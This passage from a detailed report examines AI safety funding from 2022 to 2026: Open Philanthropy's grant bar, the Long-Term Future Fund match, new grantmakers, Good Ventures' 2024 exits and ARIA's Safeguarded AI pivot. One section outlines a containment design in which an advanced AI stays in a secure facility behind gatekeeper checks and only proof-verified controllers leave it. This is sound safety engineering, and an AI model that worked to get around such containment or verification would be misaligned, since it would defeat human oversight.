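At a 5% return, spending all the money over 20 years allows about 8% a year, and spending it over 50 years allows about 5.5%. Karnofsky called the difference "not huge", although the longer plan cuts yearly spending by almost a third. He also assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of all Open Philanthropy's money. He said the final choice of tier involved "a heavy dose of intuition".

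Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of its longtermist grantmaking over the previous 18 months would have been in the top four tiers, and 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met the new bar.

That 55% is a share of dollars, not of grants. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up $129 million of that. If only those ten had met the bar and the other 132 had not, the share would still have been 55%. The actual split was surely less extreme, but the figure doesn't show how much harder it had become for a researcher who needed $30,000 to get a grant. A commenter asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, and Karnofsky does not appear to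 have replied.

The bar rose even though Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or grow. Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value in 2022, according to Berger, but it had been spending so slowly that it could still roughly double its longtermist giving before it was on course to run out of money within 20 years. The higher bar mostly reflected the number of good projects competing for the money. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in 2022, and Berger later put its annual giving at over $750 million.

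Although Open Philanthropy's total giving grew, its AI safety grants may have shrunk. A comment from July 2023 put them at over $70 million in 2022, whereas *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates $46 million for 2023. A few large multi-year grants could explain much of that difference.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and the matching offer

The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious alternative for individuals. It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000, and accepted half of the applications that passed a first screening (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). But its managers were no longer sure how much money they would have, and the fund temporarily held back roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard for funding (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

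Open Philanthropy then changed how it supported the fund. It had been an even larger donor to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community, supplying 84% of that fund's money in 2022. The chairs of both funds also worked for Open Philanthropy. In August 2023, EA Funds, which ran both funds, announced that the chairs would step down and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a six-month match, adding $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund.

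After FTX collapsed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both became keener to have an independent grantmaker. They wanted small projects to depend less on one funder, and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also hoped to reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would damage the other's reputation.

EA Funds calculated how far short the two funds would fall of what they thought they could usefully spend. Linch (2023), one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, updated the estimate in September using money already received and very credible promises:

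| Thousands of dollars a month | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Spending target | 1,000 | 800 |
| Donations expected in August | 120 | 67 |
| The same donations with the match | 360 | 200 |
| Gap estimated in August | 640 | 600 |
| Money available in September, with the match | 550 | 250 |
| Gap estimated in September | 450 | 550 |

Each funding gap depends on the fund's own bar for grants. A fund that raises its bar needs less money, so its gap can shrink without it making any more grants. The Long-Term Future Fund had raised its bar twice since November 2022, first because the whole field had less money and then because it was worried about its own cash. In September, Linch no longer considered either fund "very funding constrained", but thought both could still make good grants with more money.

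The Long-Term Future Fund used up its match by 21 December. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then and did not expect to claim the rest before the offer ended in January. Even a full match would have left the Long-Term Future Fund below its target, because $1.75 million in donations plus $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy comes to $875,000 a month over six months.

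Matching gave outside donors more say over how much the funds received, but it did not immediately make the Long-Term Future Fund less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of every matched dollar, compared with 40% of the fund's income the year before. It would probably have spent that money on other longtermist grants, so the match did not bring new money into the field. The match did remove a problem with the old system, under which an extra $1 donated to EA Funds could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less.

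Open Philanthropy would not match donations from very large donors, because it didn't want the funds to depend more on the field's existing backers. The policy made sense as a way to find new supporters, but it gave no extra incentive to the people best able to close the gap quickly.

### New grantmakers, and whether alignment was short of money

Several small grantmakers opened in 2023. Manifund began regranting with about $1.9 million, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, set aside $1 million to $1.2 million for AI safety. The Nonlinear Network, which let donors browse a shared pool of funding applications, received about 500 applications in its first round. Most of the applicants had not applied to funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund.

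The largest newcomer was Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka ran and Tallinn mainly funded. When *Launching Lightspeed Grants* appeared, Habryka thought it very likely that good applications would exceed the money available. Lightspeed received about 600 applications. In a comment under *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), Habryka reported that applicants had requested a total of around $150 million by default and $350 million at most, and that Lightspeed would probably distribute $5–10 million.

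Wentworth (2023), an alignment researcher, argued that summer in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had more promising projects than money. For years they had told Wentworth the opposite, and the change had come within a month or two. Wentworth acknowledged that the claim rested mostly on word of mouth. One commenter blamed the delayed effects of FTX, because its money had gone but many of the people it had drawn into the field were still there.

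Six hundred applications do not prove that there were many fundable projects, because applicants can ask several funders for the same money and an open call attracts weak proposals as well as strong ones. Another commenter built a rough model in which only $2–3 million of the requests were high-quality, less than Lightspeed's original $5 million budget. But the model's estimates ranged from $25,000 to $25 million, which is too wide to show whether the high-quality requests exceeded the budget.

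Habryka had evaluated the applications and found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the bar from Habryka's earlier rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka guessed that more time would have turned up another $5–10 million. The initial figure was only 10–13% of the $150 million requested, so the sceptics were right about most of the requests, but it was still more than Lightspeed could pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later reported that Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million in grants, about half to two thirds of what Habryka had first found. Habryka's estimate is one evaluator's judgement, but unlike the number of applications, it measures how much work was worth funding.

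The fund included that $9.62 million in its $21.29 million total for the round. Lightspeed was a new place to apply, but much of the money still came from Tallinn.

Other grantmakers saw a similar shortage. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, read a batch of its AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka said that many MATS participants were applying for money to continue their research, and that their applications were better than usual and time-sensitive. Both views appeared in a fundraising appeal, though Habryka also used it to express reservations about the fund.

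Wentworth also posted *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a sceptic pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund seemed to have $2 million in the bank. One of the fund's managers replied that it had $1.8 million, but had already promised some of this to grantees and was paying out more each month than it received.

Open Philanthropy's staff told one of Wentworth's commenters that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give money away fast enough. In September 2023, it had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. A worthwhile project could therefore go unfunded because the Long-Term Future Fund lacked money and Open Philanthropy lacked staff time. More donations would have helped only at the Long-Term Future Fund, since Open Philanthropy needed to hire more grantmakers.

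The confusion also caused harm. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* describes an alignment researcher who spent about six months asking people whether the field needed money or researchers more. Nobody said that it was short of money. The researcher overestimated the odds of getting a grant and began a project before approval, but the grant fell through. After learning how tight funding was, the researcher thought that earning money to donate might do more good than full-time alignment research. Another researcher decided to stop seeking grants for the time being and treat the work as a volunteer project for at least six months, though an alumni survey would still have counted that person as working in alignment.

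### Where the bridges led

Some emergency grants keep a project alive until a long-term funder takes over. Others only delay the project's closure, though this may still give people time to finish a paper or find a good job. A grant can also pay for someone to change careers, which may keep them useful to the field but may not preserve their research.

The record of funding after FTX's collapse is clearest for career changes, because Open Philanthropy published the total it granted for them, $753,162. It made these grants as part of its work to build a community focused on global catastrophic risks, so it probably wanted recipients to stay in or near that field. But a recipient who left an alignment project for a job in biosecurity would have met that aim and still been a loss to alignment.

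The extra speculation grants seem to have postponed the problem more than solved it. If the commenter was right that they drew on the next main round, they gave charities more time to find new support but did not increase the total available from the fund. The programme did continue, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* lists about 40 grantors and $20 million by February 2025, so groups that suddenly lose funding now have a larger source of quick money.

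Some organisations may have found a lasting funder through Open Philanthropy's emergency call. Confirming this would require identifying them among its ordinary grantees and checking whether it renewed their grants. Any organisation that found lasting support this way would have survived FTX's bankruptcy by becoming more dependent on the field's largest remaining funder.

The match gave the Long-Term Future Fund more time but did not secure its future. The fund's giving fell sharply in 2025, and it closed the next year. By then, *Closing the LTFF* notes, other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical AI safety and career transitions. These programmes came too late to help anyone who had given up on alignment research in 2023.

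## When the main backer changes its priorities

In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work. It had plenty of money and expected its total giving to keep growing. It estimated that this work made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it did not plan to enter new causes in the near term. The donors, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and they said it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

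### Small for the funder, large for the grantee

Good Ventures calculated both percentages from its own budget, but a grantee is affected by changes in its own income. Suppose a funder gives away $750 million a year, roughly Open Philanthropy's level at the time, and supplies $2 million of the $2.5 million spent on a subfield. If the funder leaves, the subfield loses 80% of its money, while the funder's total giving changes by 0.27%. The funder could leave eighteen such subfields and still truthfully report a cut of less than 5%.

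Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, is a real example. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* records grants of $2.96 million over two years, or $1.48 million a year. The annual amount is about 0.2% of $750 million, but about half of the $3 million Lightcone expected to spend in the year from November 2024.

The percentages also leave out money that Good Ventures had not yet started to spend. One example is funding for research on digital minds, which covers whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and what people would owe them if they did. Alexander Berger, who announced the decision for Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that his staff had been interested in exploring this as a new focus area, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Because Good Ventures had barely funded this work, it could add almost nothing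 to the 5%, however much money its researchers were hoping for.

Grants in the areas that Good Ventures kept became harder to get too. Berger warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up the donors' limited time. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would lose the ability to fund a "non-trivial chunk" of what they considered most valuable. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought that Habryka's description of the change as "huge" was a judgement call.

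### Why Moskovitz wanted to do less

Good Ventures said that working across so many areas had stretched it too thin. It wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time for. Dustin Moskovitz then spent hours replying to readers under Berger's announcement, where he was much more specific.

His first concern was attention. He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause, which was harder when he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, which did not cost much money. After long thought, he still was not convinced that it deserved the effort more than chickens, cows or pigs did, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". Small areas like this kept multiplying, and he had deferred to others about them until it became too much.

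Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did, even when others chose the grants. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but local people blamed him anyway, and a public statement barely helped. When a reader proposed that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and disclaim its choices, Moskovitz replied that he had once suggested this himself. His team had told him that critics would not accept the excuse, and he thought they were right.

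Many readers took this to be about public relations. Moskovitz called that frame too narrow and listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as resources more limited than money. He had at first agreed with a comment that mentioned his reputation, and added that work on digital minds might make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious. He later withdrew the remark. He wrote that he had not meant to argue against the work and hoped another donor would fund it and explain it.

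Good Ventures' exits make more sense as a way to avoid the arguments Moskovitz least wanted to have than as an attempt to stop criticism. One reader pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding, such as AI risk. Moskovitz described the areas it left as those that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential".

This risk is difficult for a grantee to manage because better research would not have removed it, and persuading Open Philanthropy did not help. Moskovitz wrote that he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. A group can therefore have a good relationship with the staff who investigate its grants and still lose those grants if one donor changes his mind.

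Being the dominant funder seems to have made Good Ventures more likely to leave. Berger thought having more funders would reduce the time and energy Good Ventures spent on its fields, and Moskovitz wanted others to share the work of deciding, persuading and defending. When one couple pays for most of a field, people hold them responsible for most of what happens in it, which gives them a reason to leave the parts they care about least. Replacement funding is also hardest to find for those parts if other donors have got used to relying on the couple to fund the field.

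### What the grantees objected to

Good Ventures told the grantees who were immediately affected before the announcement. Berger apologised for the "negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. One reader asked how long the transition would take and compared it to a mass layoff, for which American law requires more notice than for a single dismissal because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Nobody answered under the announcement, and neither organisation mentioned a notice period or exit grants in its statement.

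Open Philanthropy did make one exit grant to a group discussed here, in 2023. It recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone that year, of which $370,000 was an exit grant for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The exit grant would have covered about six weeks of Lightcone's later $3 million budget. It shows that Open Philanthropy sometimes softened an exit this way, but not that Good Ventures did so in 2024.

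The second complaint was that nobody published a list of what Good Ventures was leaving. Readers pieced one together in the comments: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare, digital minds and perhaps gene editing. Todd later made his own list for AI safety, which included many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, digital sentience and the rationality community. Moskovitz said he was deliberately sharing less because every detail gave people more to attack. His reluctance is understandable after that comment thread, but the other donors Good Ventures hoped would step in had to guess where the gaps were.

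Habryka also thought it was the wrong kind of boundary. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority for Good Ventures, but it could no longer get Good Ventures' money. To Habryka this looked like a "blacklist" of particular methods, associations and conclusions rather than a shorter list of causes. Moskovitz largely accepted the description. He wrote that he had needed "broad strokes" because he could not know every grantee, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community even if funding it did more good than harm. A group excluded on these grounds cannot become eligible again by changing its research topic.

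The third objection concerned earlier efforts to bring in more donors. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants partly for this purpose, and said that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged these efforts and declined to pay for them. One reader replied that Jaan Tallinn was the natural funder, since a grant programme funded by Open Philanthropy would not be independent of it. Habryka answered that Lightcone had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. Without that support, Lightcone largely stopped work on Lightspeed.

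Moskovitz apologized and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. When FTX appeared, he had felt that other large funders were on their way. That reassurance, from a company that turned out to be a fraud, is part of why the field had less funding from other sources in 2024 than it might have had.

Berger hoped to find new donors for some of the abandoned work, and the exit led Open Philanthropy to invest in finding donors sooner than planned. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, published by Open Philanthropy, describes "a surprising degree of early success" in working with other funders. Habryka doubted that a large new donor should rely on Open Philanthropy's advice, since its staff would still be thinking about Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control, and said he would be happy to leave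 Open Philanthropy's board.

### Digital minds: out and back in sixteen months

Open Philanthropy had already funded a little work on digital minds. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal* and *Mila* pages reproduce its records of two grants, for $210,552 and $237,931, to a university and an AI institute in Montreal. Both supported a single project on AI consciousness with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The field was so small that a tiny share of Good Ventures' money could have made it several times larger.

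The replacement took almost a year to appear. On 28 May 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, a joint call for applications with Macroscopic and cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund. It offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects, with a deadline of 9 July, thirteen months after the exit. A group with 7.5 months of runway, as in the earlier example, would have run out of money early in 2025, before the call opened.

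For applicants who could wait, Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered good terms, with one or two years of funding at $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university or $80,000 to $125,000 paid directly. But few people had experience judging such applications. The programme officer in charge was an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science, and the only special reason they saw for being one of the field's few grantmakers was that it was so neglected.

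The consortium could not pay for every proposal it liked. Granted AI, a site that copies funders' notices, reproduces an appeal in which Longview asks donors to cover about $2.5 million of proposals that it had vetted but not funded. That is more than five times the two Montreal grants combined.

Meanwhile, some of the field's best-known people went to work at an AI company. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to research AI welfare, and later the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been at Open Philanthropy. It also had an outside group, Eleos AI, founded by Rob Long, assess a model's welfare. These jobs kept people in the field but moved part of it inside a company whose products the field studies.

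The effect on everyone else is much harder to measure. When the consortium opened, its programme officer thought a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. There is no comparable figure for June 2024, so the field may have grown or shrunk by then. The exit probably did most harm to people who would have joined the field if Open Philanthropy had opened a programme, but took other jobs instead. A count of departures would not include them.

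On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was once again willing to support digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term strategy, case by case. Berger had not yet decided whether to hold a public call for applications, and did not think the change was "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was now working with more donors. He gave no reason for the reversal. One possible reason is that other funders in the consortium now shared the work of explaining grants and the blame for them, which removed part of Moskovitz's objection.

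The new funders changed their plans as well. The Navigation Fund handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also co-founded. Four months after Good Ventures' return, McCaleb and Chou narrowed the institute's work to two subjects, intelligence (biological and artificial) and AI-enabled life sciences, in *Sharpening Astera’s focus* (2026). Digital sentience might fit under the first, but they did not mention it. A researcher who had counted three backers in May 2025 could be less sure of one nine months later.

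Longview held a second call in 2026, under its own name, which closed on 24 July. It expected to make project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and raised the top fellowship to $150,000 a year. It wanted to support new organisations, mentorship programmes, and hires or internships at existing institutions. It thought the main obstacle to progress was the small number of people in the field. In the second call, Longview also put more weight on how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status, or merely seem to, and on trade between AI agents, which it thought had become more important now that agents act more autonomously.

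Digital minds researchers therefore have more money and more places to work than before the exit. But much of this now depends on Longview, for which the subject is a sideline. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organization directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its work. If Longview left a field to which it gave $2.5 million a year, it could explain its exit in nearly the same words Good Ventures used in 2024.

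### Lightcone: asking the readers

Lightcone runs websites and a Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, for the rationality community. This community is a loose network of people who try to reason better and who took an early interest in AI risk.

Lightcone Infrastructure lost its largest institutional backer in two steps. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* recorded a grant of $4.5 million over two years. The next grants, in 2023, were a third smaller and ended support for most of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. Habryka recalled waiting six months and then learning of the decision "out of the blue", before he had explained what the other projects needed. In 2024, Good Ventures' exit ruled out support for LessWrong too.

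Open Philanthropy's staff still valued the work. Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, as believing that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for building the AI safety field and would probably remain so. Lightcone chose which endorsements to print, though it also printed some criticism. But Rose's opinion is consistent with Good Ventures' statement that its exits were not judgments of quality.

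Lightcone could not simply turn to Tallinn, who was holding back half of any new grants to recover what he had advanced for the FTX settlement. It could not live on advertising either. Habryka estimated that advertisements would earn LessWrong about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million. So it asked the public for money, twice:

| | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the coming year | $3 million | about $2 million |
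| Level below which Lightcone expected to close or cut deeply | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Raised | over $2.1 million by 19 January 2025 | at least $1.46 million |

When the first appeal began, Lightcone Infrastructure had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending, and had postponed a $1 million interest payment on its campus. The first $1 million in donations would keep it going until May 2025, the second until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of the year. One supporter opened the appeal with $150,000 and had part of the campus gardens named after him. Smaller donors could get a T-shirt for $1,000 or a plaque on a bench for $2,000.

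The appeal closed $900,000 short of its target, but more money came in during the year. In 2025 Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run, including interest, and earned $3.2 million, leaving a $400,000 gap. Lightcone's other projects used $1.7 million in donations, and the postponed interest payment took another $1 million. Together these came to $3.1 million, which donations almost exactly covered.

Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on a donation platform, shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. That is barely above the level at which Habryka expected Lightcone to shut down, though the total may not include large gifts sent directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to add 12.5% to donations, which would bring the total to about $1.64 million. Lightcone survived, and in July 2026 it opened Lightcone Commons, through which Moskovitz has given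 to other groups.

Relying on public donations brings its own problems. Habryka's second appeal ran to almost 15,000 words, and he wrote it while running an organisation with a core team of about seven. Supporters felt entitled to comment on how Lightcone spent the money. One suggested halving salaries, which totalled $1.4 million for six people. Others asked whether LessWrong needed more features at all, or whether their donations would mostly support the campus. But no single donor could force Lightcone to close by leaving, whereas Good Ventures or FTX could have.

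### Agent foundations: below the bar

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, struggled to get funding for a different reason. Todd listed most of this work as below Open Philanthropy's bar, separately from the categories that Good Ventures had stopped funding, so the staff appear to have judged the research itself. Todd added that the staff were "not infallible" and that some of the work might deserve funding.

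The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had been the best-known organization doing this research. *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 illustrated series by MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, gave many newcomers their first clear idea of the subject. In 2024, MIRI's mathematical work belonged to a field that Open Philanthropy mostly rated below its bar for funding, and MIRI itself was on Todd's list of rationality groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

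MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, half of the $31.9 million given by MIRI's twelve largest recent supporters. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came next with $5.4 million, then the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $3.4 million and Tallinn personally with $1.6 million. These are lifetime totals, so Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income just before the exit could have been much higher or lower than half.

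MIRI stayed open, but in November 2024 Habryka described it as moving away from research and towards advocacy. In 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. An organisation that thinks disaster is close has a reason to choose advocacy over slow mathematical work whoever funds it, so the timing alone does not show that losing the funding caused the change. MIRI's donor totals also don't show what happened to its agent foundations researchers.

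Their alternatives were limited. The main one was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had planned to give $5–15 million in the round Todd helped judge and gave more than $19 million. He still thought there were gaps. Coefficient's large grant to Resolution in 2026 shows that the same funder can later put far more into theoretical alignment work. But a grant to a new organisation helps the earlier researchers only if they are still available, want to work there and study something it wants to support.

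The agent foundations community was also exposed to Lightcone's troubles, since groups with separate grants can still depend on each other. Habryka wrote that most of the good alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. If Lightcone had closed in 2025, researchers with no connection to its finances would have lost their main place to publish and argue, although Habryka promised to find the site's archive a good home.

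### Why the three fared differently

| | Digital minds | Lightcone | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the money stopped | Donors declined to expand | Donors left the community around it | Staff rated most work below the bar |
| Other donors | Longview, Macroscopic, Navigation Fund | Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, many readers | Mainly Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
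| Public interest | Growing quickly | Millions of visitors a year | Small and specialised |
| Hosts | Universities, charities, AI companies | Its own organisation and campus | MIRI, until it turned to advocacy |
| Good Ventures' later position | Open again in October 2025 | Not part of that reversal | Large grants to theoretical work in 2026 |

Alternative donors helped in all three cases, but how they chose what to fund mattered. Longview and its partners wanted a field of digital minds research to exist and designed a programme for it, so people they had never met could apply. Most of Lightcone's donors already used what it made. An agent foundations researcher had to compete in a general round against projects that were easier to explain.

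Public interest helped the other two communities in different ways. Lightcone could appeal to its own audience, and well-known writers passed the request on. For example, Astral Codex Ten, a large blog, shared the second appeal in *Open Thread 413*. Digital minds researchers had no such audience, but their subject was becoming harder for companies and donors to ignore. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models devoted 22 of its 123 pages to whether the models might deserve moral consideration. Progress in AI raised interest in both communities, which neither had planned, and it might have helped them much less if the exit had come five years earlier.

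The same progress probably hurt agent foundations relative to empirical work. As language models improved, donors could fund experiments on systems people were using, and theory about idealised agents seemed less relevant. This is a guess about how donors think, but it fits the staff's bar and MIRI's own change of direction.

Host institutions mattered because they could receive and hold grants. Longview's fellows could hold their money through a university, and the 2026 call offered to refer applicants to institutions that might take them. Even so, *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship*, a call for 15 people to spend a week in Cambridge in August 2026, says that career paths in the field are less clear than in AI safety. A host can also fail while donors are still willing to fund it. According to Habryka, Oxford University had imposed a hiring freeze and a fundraising block on its Future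 of Humanity Institute, a partner in the Montreal project, and the institute had closed by 2024.

After the 2024 exit, Lightcone was still running the same website and campus. MIRI, by contrast, outlived its largest listed donor's support but then stopped being mainly a research organization. It kept its name and some of its donors, but mathematicians had one fewer potential employer in agent foundations.

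## Programmes that ended or changed course

A government programme can spend its whole budget and still leave researchers without the money they were counting on. Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024 while its total giving grew, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later did something similar within a single programme. Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and ends in December 2027. Since the programme began, ARIA has cancelled an £18 million award, dropped a follow-on call, rewritten the programme's aims and changed its director.

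### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted mathematical guarantees because nobody can test an AI system in every situation that a power grid might present. An advanced AI system would work inside a secure facility, and only narrower products with checked guarantees would leave it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the first call for teams to develop the machine learning, describes the method.

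For a power grid, engineers and AI assistants would first write a world model $M$, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, and a safety specification $S$, which defines the outcomes to avoid. The advanced AI would then produce a controller $\pi$ along with a proof certificate, evidence that a small, trusted program can check. People would use the controller only if

$$\Pr_M(\pi \text{ violates } S) \le \varepsilon$$

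where $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk they are willing to accept. A backup controller, with stronger guarantees but worse performance, would take over whenever verification failed.

The guarantee holds only within the model $M$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that $M$ is wrong in some way that matters, the real risk could be about 1%. The guarantee would still be useful, because people could concentrate on checking the model and the specification instead of everything the AI wrote.

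ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

| Original area | Its job | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages, databases and interfaces for writing models and checking proofs | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | AI that writes world models, reasons about them and trains safe controllers | Cancelled it and moved its £18 million to tooling |
| Applications | Products for energy, health care, supply chains and similar fields | Dropped the second stage and turned to cybersecurity |

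Many of the funded researchers are mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded theory projects, 16 of them at universities. The others include work by two independent researchers and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work on AI safety, which is close to agent foundations and had few other possible funders. ARIA also paid six teams from fields such as economics and law to study how society should set and govern the safety specifications, according to an older version of the page.

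### An £18 million award with no winner

ARIA wanted a single non-profit to do all the machine learning, and ran a two-stage competition to find it. In the first stage, in spring 2025, it offered £1 million in total to up to five teams of one or two people, who would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Anyone could enter the second stage, but teams without first-stage funding had to prepare at their own expense. Teams that missed the first deadline could submit a short proposal until 17 August and, if it was good enough, meet the programme's staff.

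The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Applicants had to submit a proposal of 30 to 50 pages and evidence that other funders would give at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. Ideally, they would also attach letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded. The winner would have had at least £21.6 million for two years' work, starting in early 2026.

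In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought this was possible "so close to applications closing", but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The interview gives no date for the decision, but his description suggests that it came shortly before the application deadline of 1 October, unless ARIA had moved that deadline.

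His reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Four or five leading models in a row had beaten his expectations, and METR's tests of their abilities showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the required abilities soon, so a special team would have spent £18 million on things AI companies were about to provide anyway.

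ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's later call for cybersecurity projects, provides some evidence for this. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which off-the-shelf models had to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a good deal since. However, these tasks began with a finished specification, and describing a power grid and everything that must not happen to it is a different kind of problem.

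The larger weakness in Dalrymple's explanation is that the award was also about how the organisation would be run. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on organisational ones, such as how the board would work, how to keep the technology secure and how to stop a later owner from abandoning the mission. A better commercial model doesn't provide an independent, well-governed non-profit. Faster progress might even have made such a non-profit more valuable, a possibility Dalrymple did not discuss in the interview.

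ARIA later gave reasons that bear on the organisation. The original plan was based on the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now says on its *Safeguarded AI* page is false. Keeping one powerful system in a secure facility protects people less if others can obtain something similar. The programme's new director also thought countries were less likely to agree in time on a common gatekeeper system, ARIA's name for the checks between a powerful AI and the outside world.

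### What happened to the applications teams

In 2025, ARIA planned to choose two to four fields for the applications area in July 2026 and have products or real pilot projects in them by the end of 2027. In early 2026 it announced that it would not open the second stage. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

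These teams kept the money ARIA had promised them, but lost the chance to compete for the much larger sums that would have paid to turn their prototypes into products. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. It was already working with industrial partners, who may be able to pay for the next step. A university team with a less commercial application would probably find it harder to get such funding.

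ARIA opened the replacement, a £20 million cybersecurity call, on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to write critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and one more team to attack the results. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for choosing a new target.

This suits people who already do formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification. It is much less useful to someone who spent two years modelling drug deliveries. It also creates few jobs for its size. ARIA expected a typical team to have two to four people, and six teams of four would employ 24. It expected a typical team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over 15 months, which is roughly half of a team's grant.

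ARIA limited the new proposals to five pages and promised decisions within a month of the first deadline. The projects were due to start on 1 September, but in early December ARIA was still saying on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce the winners in the coming months. Later applicants can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews their proposals in quarterly batches. All projects have to finish by November 2027, so each month of waiting shortens the grant.

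### A new director and a new plan

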